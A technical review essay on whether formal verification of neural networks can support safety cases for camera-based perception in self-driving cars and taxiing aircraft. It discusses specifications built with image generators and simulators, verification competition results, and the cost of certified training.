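Some defenders of verification agree with the critics about pixel balls. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could form. They want to replace the ball with a set such as the images between a clear view and a foggy one. But a person must still say what the image each set is built around shows, and nobody can list every such image the vehicle will encounter.

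Grese and Pasareanu suggest a partial solution to the last difficulty. Their method groups training examples that share a label and verifies a region around the centre of each group. The vehicle could then check whether its current input lies in a verified region and rely less on the network when it does not. This might work well when the inputs are a few physical measurements, but camera images change so much from frame to frame that most of them could fall outside every verified region.

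### When the proof fails

Engineers can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, so they don't have to trust the verifier. A proof is much harder to check. Cordeiro and colleagues warn that a counterexample found in exact arithmetic may no longer be one when the network runs with rounded numbers, but engineers can also find this out by running the network.

How much an engineer learns from a counterexample depends on the input set. A counterexample from a pixel ball may be a pattern of tiny changes that no weather could produce. A counterexample from a family of foggy images comes with a fog strength, say 0.41, which a test team can recreate for a test drive. Ghalan and colleagues report that fog at some intermediate strengths pushed the steering past their limit when fog at full strength did not.

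Engineers can also retrain the network on its counterexamples. Spiegelman, Amir and Katz (2025), in *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification*, tested this on three standard sets of small pictures. In each round of training, the network selected pictures for a person to label. A verifier then searched near each newly labelled picture for up to ten counterexamples, excluding a small region around each one it found so that the next would differ. The researchers gave the counterexamples the original picture's label and added them to the training data. For comparison, they also generated extra pictures with a gradient attack, which changes the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error and takes less computing time than verification.

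Spiegelman and colleagues measured a smaller advantage for the verifier's examples than their claim that these contributed "substantially more" suggests. They compared three ways of choosing pictures by accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the rounds of training. The verifier's examples did better in six of the nine comparisons and worse in three. Averaged over the three picture sets, the advantage ranged from 0.0003 to 0.01. Verification can therefore help engineers improve a network even if no proof ever reaches a safety case, but searches that need less computation provide much of the same help.

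### Verification as one item of evidence

Ghalan and colleagues write that formal verification can be one part of a safety case but not a substitute for one, and that it complements simulation. The methods have different strengths. A proof covers every fog strength in the declared set, a simulation shows how the vehicle responds as errors build up over time, and a road test can expose problems that nobody thought to model.

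Authors with industrial ties take similar positions. Elboher and colleagues say formal verification could "partially" meet the needs of certification, but they acknowledge that current tools scale poorly. Airbus will not use the networks they studied in its products, but analyses like theirs help it develop more robust ones. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), which Audi and the supplier DENSO helped fund, is more optimistic. It examines an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint and reports potential for formal methods "even on very complex neural networks", though it describes this as an initial result. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys formal methods for automated driving but describes simulation and real-world testing as essential.

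Some sources that support the middle position do not endorse proofs about the network itself. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) reports on workshops with automotive experts in Sweden. It recommends simulated tests of the whole system and "safety cages", which monitor a network and keep its output within safe limits. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues work on verification themselves, but in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) they say that existing methods "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" and propose statistical guarantees instead.

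The middle position is that verification can contribute to a safety case for perception, which Khlaaf and Ryan deny, even though, as they point out, no proof shows that a detector finds every pedestrian. This is compatible with the weak claim from the previous section, since a proof can be evidence and still cost more than it is worth.

### The critics' rejoinder

Critics can reply that researchers choose properties because they can prove them, and that these properties may have little to do with what causes accidents. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes robustness to small changes as a tempting choice because it "naturally admits a precise mathematical formulation". Engineers want perception to detect all and only the things that affect the vehicle's decisions, but it is unclear how anyone could formalise that.

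Published experiments partly support the critics. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) verifies a network that decides whether a runway is visible. The experimenters shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels to suit current tools. They counted a runway as visible if it filled more than 25 pixels and as absent if it filled less than 1, and they discarded everything in between to separate the classes better. The discarded images show a runway just coming into view, and are presumably among the hardest to judge.

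The Airbus study has a similar limitation. Its classifier got 1,145 of 1,342 test images right, and Elboher and colleagues checked robustness only around those. This is sensible, but it means the property they checked did not cover the most obvious hazard, which is that the classifier gets about one ordinary image in seven wrong.

Defenders can answer that engineers should start with the hazards and then ask which can be expressed in a usable formula, instead of starting with the formulas. Ghalan and colleagues partly do this by deriving their steering limit from the width of the lane. But they left out rain because their simulator renders it partly at random, which their method cannot represent. A hazard analysis would still include rain, and the safety case would have to cover it with tests.

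## Whether a perception requirement can be written as a specification

Ghalan and colleagues could calculate foggy images but not rainy ones, and most attempts to supply a missing specification depend on a calculation of this kind. Instead of describing a set of images directly, engineers choose a few numbers, s, such as a fog strength or a distance, and a function g that turns those numbers into an image. The specification becomes

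for every s in S, f(g(s)) lies in Y(s).

S is easy to write because it is only a few intervals, and the allowed outputs can now depend on s. If s includes the car's true position, this removes the obstacle that Mitra and colleagues described for lane detectors, because the verifier has that position. However, the proof covers only the images that g can produce, so its value depends on how closely those images match a real camera's.

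The function g can be a line of arithmetic, a trained image generator or a simulator. A group working with Audi instead trained a second network to recognise the images to which a requirement applies.

### Brightness, contrast and camera motion

Engineers can combine the brightness shift that Elboher and colleagues verified with a change of contrast. For an image x₀ whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, let

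g(b, c) = x₀ + c·x₀ + b,

where b is the shift and c stretches or shrinks the contrast. The input set might let b run from −0.1 to 0.1 and c from −0.2 to 0.2. For a fixed x₀, g is linear in b and c, so an engineer can put it in front of the network as an extra layer. Real pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 1, but two ReLUs take care of that, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) cuts z off at both ends. An ordinary verifier can then treat the whole calculation as a network with two inputs.

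*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra et al., 2019) develops this idea for a wide range of image changes. Its framework, Semantify-NN, places "semantic perturbation layers" before an image classifier so that existing verifiers can handle more than norm-bounded changes to pixel values.

A set like this also avoids the problem with the pedestrian at dusk, whose coat could become indistinguishable from the road within a pixel ball. A brightness shift changes the coat and the road by the same amount, so the coat stays 8 steps lighter than the road for every b, unless pixels reach the end of the scale. Cutting the contrast by 20% still leaves a difference of 6.4 steps. The label "pedestrian" therefore remains correct throughout the set.

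Rotation is harder because a pixel's new value depends non-linearly on the angle. *GSmooth* (2022) compares several methods for such changes. VeriVis tries every possible outcome, which works when the parameter has finitely many values. DeepG uses linear relaxations, the straight-line bounds described in the first section. GSmooth uses randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many randomly disturbed copies of an image and takes a vote. The guarantee applies to the vote, so the vehicle would have to use the vote too. In practice, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

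Camera motion requires knowledge of the scene as well as the image. If a camera slides sideways by t metres, an object Z metres in front of it moves across the image by

F × t / Z pixels,

where F is the focal length measured in pixels. With F = 1,000, a slide of 10 cm moves an object 10 metres away by 10 pixels and an object 100 metres away by one pixel. A single image doesn't contain Z, so g needs a model of the scene's geometry.

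A flat surface makes this simple, because a formula called a homography relates any two views of it. A point with image coordinates (u, v) moves to

u′ = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + h₉),

and a similar formula gives v′. The numbers h depend on how the camera moved. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* uses this to derive a formula from camera position to pixel values, and then linear bounds on each pixel that a verifier can use. Its runway classifier suits the method, since a runway is nearly flat. Applied to a street, the same formula would treat a pedestrian as a picture painted on the road.

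For scenes that are not flat, Hanjiang Hu and four colleagues supplied the geometry by scanning rooms. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes their MetaRoom benchmark, which uses a dense cloud of measured points to calculate what a camera would record from each position. The networks sort images of 32 by 56 pixels into 20 classes of indoor object, and must keep the same answer while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. In the examples, the limit on movement is 0.00001 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond, and the limit on rotation is 0.00025 degrees. Hu and colleagues have also certified perception under camera motion by smoothing, which *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) lists among methods for structured camera disturbances.

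All these methods still need a person to label x₀, and they rely on the formula describing the real disturbance. At dusk, street lamps come on and the camera lengthens its exposure, which blurs moving objects, so subtracting a constant from every pixel does not reproduce the change. A blend between a clear and a foggy image may also differ from real fog. But engineers can check such a formula fairly directly by photographing one scene in both conditions and comparing the second photograph with the calculated image.

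### Learning the precondition from examples

Other requirements do not start from a known image. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to show that a network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. They considered it practically impossible to write "the road bends strongly to the right" as constraints on pixels, so they trained a classifier to detect such bends.

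1. People label the training images according to whether the road bends right.
2. Engineers train a small classifier, h, on those labels. Its inputs are the values of neurons in a layer near the output of the network under test, f.
3. A verifier cuts f at that layer and searches for neuron values at which h reports a right-hand bend while the remaining layers of f suggest the far left.

If no such values exist, no image can produce them, so the verifier can ignore all the layers before the cut. This also makes the problem much smaller, since the input images for these networks may have millions of pixels.

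A search that allows any neuron values is too broad, because most combinations never occur. Cheng and colleagues report that starting instead from every possible grid of pixels produces counterexamples that are images without texture, which experts reject. They therefore recorded the range of values each neuron took on the training images and searched only within those ranges. If a neuron's recorded values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, for example, the verifier considered only that interval. Separate intervals were often too loose, for the same reason as in the two-neuron example of the first section, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

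The resulting proof covers an image only if the neuron values it produces fall inside the recorded ranges. A monitor in the vehicle has to check this for every image and raise a warning when the values fall outside the ranges.

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to Audi's waypoint network, using images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. They proved, under the monitored condition, that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on at such bends, and suspected the network itself was the reason. This gap is serious because a car that drives straight on at a bend also leaves its lane, and that mistake seems more likely than steering to the far left.

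The proof also depends on h being right. Cheng and colleagues first assume that h is perfect on all images, then consider its errors. If h reports a right bend where there is none, the verifier checks an image it could have skipped, which may make the proof fail unnecessarily but cannot make it succeed wrongly. If h misses a right bend, the proof does not cover that image. They therefore claim the guarantee only with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that the road bends right and h reports that it does not. Even this weaker guarantee requires f to behave safely on any training images that h missed.

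That probability can be misleadingly high because γ is a share of all images. If one image in 1,000 shows a pedestrian and h misses half of these pedestrians, γ is 0.0005. The guarantee then holds with a probability of 99.95%, although the proof covers only half the images with a pedestrian. A safety case would need the miss rate among images with a pedestrian.

A deeper difficulty is that h takes its inputs from f, so it will probably tend to fail on the same images as f. Those are the images for which an engineer most wants a proof. Suppose low sun causes the early layers of f to turn a right-hand bend into neuron values typical of a left-hand bend. Then f steers left, h detects no right-hand bend, and the proof does not apply to the image. The monitor may also raise no warning, because the values are ordinary.

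Cheng and colleagues ran into a related problem when the classifier they trained for traffic in adjacent lanes performed close to chance. Their explanation is that a network that outputs only a waypoint discards information it does not need to produce one, so little of that information remains near the output.

The critics' objection to defining a requirement with a second program is weaker here, because deciding which way a road bends is easier than computing a waypoint.

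### Putting an image generator before the network

An aircraft taxiing along a runway has a requirement that is easy to state, which is to stay on the runway, but hard to translate into limits on camera images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a network that generates images. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex.)

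Their controller is a network that reads an 8-by-16-pixel image from a camera on the wing of a Cessna. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a fixed formula converts the two estimates into a steering angle. The images come from a flight simulator, and Sydney Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to imitate them. A GAN is a pair of networks in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables. These have no assigned meaning, but are meant to account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centreline is visible.

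Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use branch and bound to find the smallest and largest steering angle over the whole cell and all values of the latent variables.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next.
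4. Repeat step 3, and check whether the aircraft can leave the runway or must approach its centre.

The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. The result is inconclusive for some cells near the edge where the aircraft points away from the centreline and probably has no time to turn back. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds from anywhere on the runway and remains there. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) later obtained a tighter result by tracking how the steering depends on position. The older method's final region is 175% larger than the one in that paper.

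These guarantees are about driving and are stated without reference to pixels, but they hold only for images the generator can produce. To see how much the generator leaves out, Sydney Katz and colleagues searched for the closest image it could make to each training image. They measured the gap as a Euclidean distance, where turning one pixel from white to black counts as 1. The check exposed another generator that had learned to produce only the stretches between the dashes. But it covers only the training images, and all 10,000 come from the same 200 metres of runway. Other weather and times of day remain future work. The proof also doesn't cover images that are merely close to a generated one. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the generator with pixel noise to cover those images too.

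They also had to narrow the input set. Extreme latent values often produced images with artefacts in early results, so they reduced the range of each latent variable from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8. According to their distance measure, this reduced coverage only slightly, but because the variables have no identifiable meaning, no one can say which runway conditions the narrower range excludes.

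An engineer would like to prove that the network recognises every image of a car 5 metres ahead as such. Cai and colleagues explain that a verifier can prove this only for the images a particular GAN produces when its input is "5 metres", and that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world.

### Compressed driving images

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) applies a similar method, SEVIN, to steering in the CARLA driving simulator. SEVIN uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each greyscale image from 80 × 64 = 5,120 pixels to 8 numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The verifier therefore has about 600 times fewer input dimensions to cover.

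One approach groups images by steering action, encodes each group, and encloses its codes in a convex region. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks the decoder and controller together. A typical property requires every code in the left-turn region to make the controller steer left.

Two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, satisfied all five properties on clean images, and each proof took less than a second. When brightness varied between 80% and 120% of the original, NvidiaNet failed one property. ResNet18 failed none until the range reached 50% to 150%, when it failed two. Parameshwaran and Wang also verified two of the properties directly on pixels, which took between 3 and 5 seconds, roughly 7 to 11 times as long, although the pixel sets differed from the sets of decoded images.

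The method has a problem with what its properties mean, which matters more than its speed. Its formal definition assigns an image to a group according to the output of the controller under test. If the controller steers right on an image of a left-hand bend, the image is put in the right-turn group, and the property requires the controller to steer right on it. A proof would then show only that the controller behaves consistently within each region. Elsewhere, Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as steering commands recorded from the simulator's autopilot. If so, the property compares the controller with the autopilot, which is a real requirement as long as the autopilot drives well.

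The regions may also leave out many images. Parameshwaran and Wang build them from codes within two standard deviations of a group's centre, then enlarge them slightly. Two standard deviations cover 95% of a bell curve in one dimension, but a ball of that radius in eight dimensions contains only about 14% of a bell-shaped cloud, because small deviations in each dimension add up. If the codes spread out roughly this way, most images lie outside the region, almost certainly including the unusual ones.

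Finally, they assume that the controller steers almost identically on an original image and on its reconstruction, and aim for a difference of about 1%, which they can measure on recorded images. A theorem in their paper is meant to show that verifying the decoded images is equivalent to verifying the originals, but that follows only if the decoder reproduces the originals exactly.

### Generators with physical inputs

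If a generator's latent variables have no physical meaning, an engineer cannot tell whether a proof over a range of them covers low sun. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this by training a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting. Its input set is then a box of environmental conditions, which an engineer can compare with the operational design domain. The calculation allows those conditions to change arbitrarily from one frame to the next, which no real scene does. This makes the proof harder but does not invalidate it.

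One of their test cases is a car that must brake before it reaches a stationary obstacle. They divided starting distances of up to 60 metres and speeds of up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Using an older GAN from Cai and colleagues, they determined that 6,536 cells were safe and that each of the other 3,464 contained at least one starting point that leads to a crash. Most of those crashes would happen with any controller, because the car's maximum deceleration in the model is 7.93 m/s². From speed v it needs v²/15.86 metres to stop, which is more than the available distance at about 31% of the starting points.

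Akinwande and colleagues tested how well each generator imitates the simulator's images, using images they had kept out of training. They measured structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images.

| Task | Generator | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | simplified GAN from Sydney Katz and colleagues | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | best generator with physical inputs | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN from Cai and colleagues | 0.449 |
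| Braking, greyscale | generator with physical inputs | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN from Cai and colleagues | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | generator with physical inputs | 0.823 |

The proof that settled all 10,000 braking cells used the lowest-scoring generator in the table. Akinwande and colleagues write that this GAN reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses its structure. A verifier can therefore settle every cell using images that look little like the road. With the better colour generator, they have settled just over 80% of the cells so far. Even that generator's images imitate a simulator's, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee links their generator to the camera it replaces.

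### Taking the ground truth from a simulator

With CAMUS, Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using the simulator itself as g. Its input s lists everything in the scene, including the number and positions of the pedestrians, so the correct answer is available before the simulator draws the image. If p is the perception network, the requirement is

for every s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε.

The network must recover the description of the scene from the image, with an error of at most ε. Engineers can leave irrelevant details, such as decoration, out of the description and require only the number and positions of pedestrians. Girard-Satabin and colleagues also separate perception from the part that decides how to drive. A manufacturer could then verify the perception network once and re-verify only the decision part for a country with different traffic rules.

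The published version of CAMUS (2020) includes results for the toy problem in which white pixels represent obstacles. The general-purpose solver Z3 proved that the network never misses an obstacle in the bottom half of the image. The proof took 0.04 seconds for images of 3 by 3 pixels, 30 seconds for 5 by 5, and 434 seconds for 7 by 7. Three other solvers were slower or failed, and none solved the largest case within an hour.

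For the largest case, Girard-Satabin and colleagues count 19,650 possible images, all with at most three obstacles. The network is small enough that a computer could test it on every one of them. But their published input constraint requires only that each pixel be black or white, which allows 2^49 images, or more than 500 trillion. If Z3 worked with that larger set, it proved something that exhaustive testing could not easily have shown.

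The experiment does not yet translate a simulator into a formula, which is the step that makes CAMUS appealing. Its simulator is a short script, and the solver receives a handwritten constraint instead. Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave a method for translating real simulators to future work, and note that a realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of parameters. Trained generators are attractive because they are neural networks, which a verifier can process directly, while a simulator is an ordinary program that must first be translated. Akinwande and colleagues in effect train a small network to stand in for the CARLA simulator, and accept the errors this introduces.

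Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that for a network trained on simulated images to work on real ones, the simulated images must look enough like real ones and cover sufficiently diverse situations. A solver cannot check either condition, because both concern the world outside the simulator.

### Specifying object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a score, whereas a classifier returns one label and a steering network returns one angle. Anyone writing a requirement for a detector must first decide when a box counts as finding an object.

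The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area shared by the reported box and the true box by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels high. A reported box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right, shares 3,000 pixels with it. Together they cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With thresholds of 0.5 for both score and IoU, the specification could be:

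for every x in X, at least one box has a score of at least 0.5 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

This permits the detector to find the pedestrian with different boxes in different images. A counterexample is an image on which every box fails. A verifier can simplify the proof by choosing one box in advance and showing that it always succeeds, but it may then fail to prove a true specification. For example, one box might find the pedestrian in the darker images of the set and a neighbouring box in the brighter ones. Splitting the set by brightness would solve this.

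IoU is also difficult to specify because areas are products of widths and heights, and the standard language for verifiers allows only linear constraints. Engineers can replace it with a stricter linear condition. If each edge of the reported box stays within 4 pixels of the true edge, the IoU in this example is at least 0.73. A network that meets the linear condition therefore meets the IoU threshold, but one that fails the condition may still meet the threshold.

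The specification does not constrain boxes where there is no pedestrian. A detector that covered every image with high-confidence boxes would satisfy it, but a car using that detector would brake repeatedly for no reason. Ruling this out requires a second specification for images of an empty road.

The specification still needs the true bounding box. A person can draw it for small disturbances of one image, but for a wider set of images it has to come from a generator or simulator that records where it placed the pedestrian. Object detection therefore complicates the output side of the specification without settling which images to include.

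### How much of the critics' premise survives

None of these researchers wrote a formula over pixel values that identifies images of a pedestrian, or even of a runway, so Khlaaf and Ryan are still right on that point. But they went on to conclude that nobody can give a verifier a requirement that matters for safety, and the taxiing study is evidence against that. Its requirement that the aircraft stay on the runway comes from the hazard and was not chosen to suit the tool, and a verifier can check it once a generator is in place.

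The critics can reply that the verifier checked a different requirement, about generated images. The result carries over to a real aircraft only if, for every image the camera might record, the generator can produce one close enough to it and the proof allows for the remaining difference. Engineers have to test this condition because they can't prove it without defining the set of all possible camera images, which nobody could do.

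Testing can only partly support the assumption that the generator can closely match every camera image. If an engineer checks 3,000 independently chosen images against the generator and all of them have a close enough match, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 images lack one. At 30 images a second, 1 in 1,000 is still 108 images an hour. The 1 in 1,000 bound holds only for the conditions in which the engineer collected the images.

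This is still better than testing the network alone. The proof covers every combination within the set, so the tests only have to show that the set is realistic. The image model also does not depend on the network's weights, so a manufacturer that retrains the network has to repeat the proof, which takes computing time, but can keep its evidence about the image model. An engineer can sometimes check the assumption during operation, as Cheng and colleagues do with their monitor, though theirs checks only that the neuron values are familiar.

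The strength of the critics' objection therefore depends on the requirement. A brightness formula has one or two parameters, and a few photographs can show where it is inaccurate. A runway has a standard shape and markings, so a generator has relatively little to learn. For "detect every pedestrian", the generator would have to produce every pedestrian the car might encounter. Showing that it leaves nobody out is about as hard as showing that the detector misses nobody.

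## Whether the verifiers are strong and reliable enough

Even if everyone accepts an engineer's specification, including the image model behind it, a verifier still has to determine in a reasonable time whether the network meets it, and the engineer has to be able to trust the answer. The 2026 verification competition offers evidence on both.

### What the winner settled

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 150, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if its guesses were right more than 15 times in 16.

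The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 groups, called benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The mix of questions inflates this rate. Almost a third of the questions (1,080) concern tiny networks that classify sentences and have one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN settled all of those, and all 186 ACAS Xu questions. Of the 209 questions it left open, 207 concern networks that process or generate images.

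The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eleven image benchmarks, ordered roughly by how many input numbers the specification lets vary. The first and last rows come from a smaller second track.

| Benchmark | Numbers that vary | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCTSDB-YOLO | 2 | 39 | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller behind an image generator | 4 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
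| Generated images of a car ahead | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| MetaRoom (moving camera) | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Reduced YOLO | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 (standard photograph classifier) | up to 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
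| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

### What the image tasks contain

Some of these networks are much smaller than their names suggest. For the reduced YOLO, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the main body of the object detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels and outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 × 13 grid, or 845 boxes. At least one box must keep detecting the object with enough confidence, much as in the detector specification of the previous section. Proving this for 66 of 72 images is an advance on verifying single-image classification, but a full-HD colour picture contains 6.2 million pixel values, almost 770 times as many as this detector takes.

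Vision transformers are a newer type of image network in which each patch of the image can influence how the network processes every other patch. The two in the competition have 2 and 3 layers and about 70,000 parameters each, because the same team made them shallow and narrow to keep verification feasible. They classify only 59.78% and 62.21% of ordinary test images correctly. Even when each pixel could change by only one brightness step out of 255, α,β-CROWN did not resolve 77 of 200 questions.

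The MetaRoom benchmark moves a camera by about 0.00001 metres, but its specification only approximates that movement. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues calculated the smallest and largest value each pixel takes during the movement, then let all 5,376 values vary independently within those limits. This ignores how the pixels change together, just as plain intervals ignored the connection between two neurons in the first section. The 93 proofs still cover the camera movement, because the resulting set contains every image the movement produces. The set also contains other images, so the six counterexamples may be images that no camera position produces.

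On traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples but did not prove robustness in any case. Two of the three classifiers label more than 95% of German test signs correctly, but the verification tests allowed each pixel to change by up to 15 brightness steps. The networks round their weights to +1 or −1, so they take little compute to run. The counterexamples are useful to an engineer, though a safety case needs proofs.

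The Collins Aerospace network has 1.8 million parameters, and its 1.2 million inputs bring it the closest to the input size of a full-sized camera network. Four tools refuted all six of its properties, so the benchmark shows that searching for counterexamples can work at this size but provides no evidence that proving a property can.

For several benchmarks, including CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed the questions that a basic form of CROWN could already answer, so these figures understate how often the tools would succeed on ordinary images. But the same team proposed these benchmarks and builds the winning tool, and it presumably chose networks the tool could handle.

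Mitra and colleagues refer to perception networks with billions of parameters, and Cheng and colleagues to input images with millions of pixels. The gap in scale between the competition's networks and those in current vehicles is very likely large, but its exact size is uncertain because neither figure is a manufacturer's specification of a network in a car on sale.

### Few inputs, large networks

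Size alone doesn't decide whether a proof succeeds. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover changes to anything from a single pixel to every pixel value. Fifteen proofs took less than half a minute each. The other three, presumably those where the most pixels change, took about 18 minutes each.

The table's top rows are more encouraging for the specifications in the previous section. The taxiing benchmark uses the generator and controller from Sydney Katz and colleagues. Eight verifiers settled all 60 of its questions, as did the sampling-based SobolBox. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions about networks that generate an image of a car ahead and then estimate its distance. These networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

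A single neuron shows why having few inputs helps. Suppose it reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights, of which 14 are +0.1 and 13 are −0.1. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the weighted sum entering its ReLU is 0.05 on the original image.

In a pixel ball, every pixel can move in whichever direction changes the sum most, so the sum can change by up to 27 × 0.1 × ε = 2.7ε. If ε is 2 brightness steps (2/255), the sum can change by up to about 0.02. It stays positive, and the ReLU acts as a straight line. If ε is 8 steps, the sum can change by up to about 0.08 and have either sign, so the verifier has to relax the ReLU or split on it.

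A brightness shift b changes all 27 pixels equally, so most of the positive and negative contributions cancel and the sum changes by only 0.1b. Even a shift of 25 steps changes the sum by only 0.01, and the ReLU stays linear over that range. A verifier can therefore cover a large brightness change more easily than a small pixel ball, if its bounds account for all the pixels changing together.

### The price of a provable network

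Engineers can also use certified training, which makes a network easier to verify by training it for provable bounds as well as correct answers. Konstantin Kaulen, of RWTH Aachen University, trained six classifiers this way and tested each with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier also proves that the label stays the same throughout the pixel ball.

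| Images | Allowed change per pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
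| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes. A network trained for changes of up to 8 brightness steps classifies 57.19% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but only 35.49% come with a proof that no such change would make the answer wrong. The same design trained for 2 steps classifies 83.54% of unaltered pictures correctly, so a manufacturer would lose 26 percentage points of everyday accuracy by choosing the wider guarantee. That guarantee still would not cover the 20-step brightening when a cloud moves off the sun.

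A faster verifier would barely help with the 8-step networks. For the normal one, the gap between standard and certified accuracy is 21.7 points, and timeouts account for at most 1.34 of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for the rest, so the property doesn't hold for those images. A faster verifier could help more with the wide network at 2 steps, where unresolved cases account for up to 14.33 points of the 25.09-point gap.

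Kaulen wanted to draw attention to the computing time. Altogether, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing without producing an answer.

None of these classifiers is used for driving. Training a network to keep its steering within a limit under a change with few parameters may reduce accuracy less than training it to keep the same label for every image in a pixel ball. But if certified training has a similar effect on driving networks, it could make ordinary driving worse. A safety case would have to account for that loss as well as the benefit of the proof.

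### Why exact answers can take so long

A problem in logic called 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false makes a formula such as

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)

true as a whole. Nobody knows a method that solves every formula of this kind quickly. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, turns such formulas into ReLU networks. A simple way to do so is as follows:

1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each letter, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
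2. For the bracket (a or b or not c), add the neuron ReLU(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when the bracket is false and 0 when it is true.
3. For each letter, add a term such as a − 2 ReLU(a − ½). Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends, so it detects inputs that are neither true nor false.
4. Ask the verifier whether any input makes all these outputs zero at once.

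Any 3-SAT formula can be encoded as a ReLU network and a property to verify, so that an input violating the property exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that settled every ReLU network quickly would therefore also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once. Problems that are this hard to solve but easy to check are called NP-complete. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as an obstacle to scaling verification.

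NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real questions are easier. Four tools settled all 100 SAT ReLU questions, which involve up to 100 letters. Difficulty in practice depends largely on how many ReLUs remain undecided after bound propagation, since the verifier may have to split each one into two cases.

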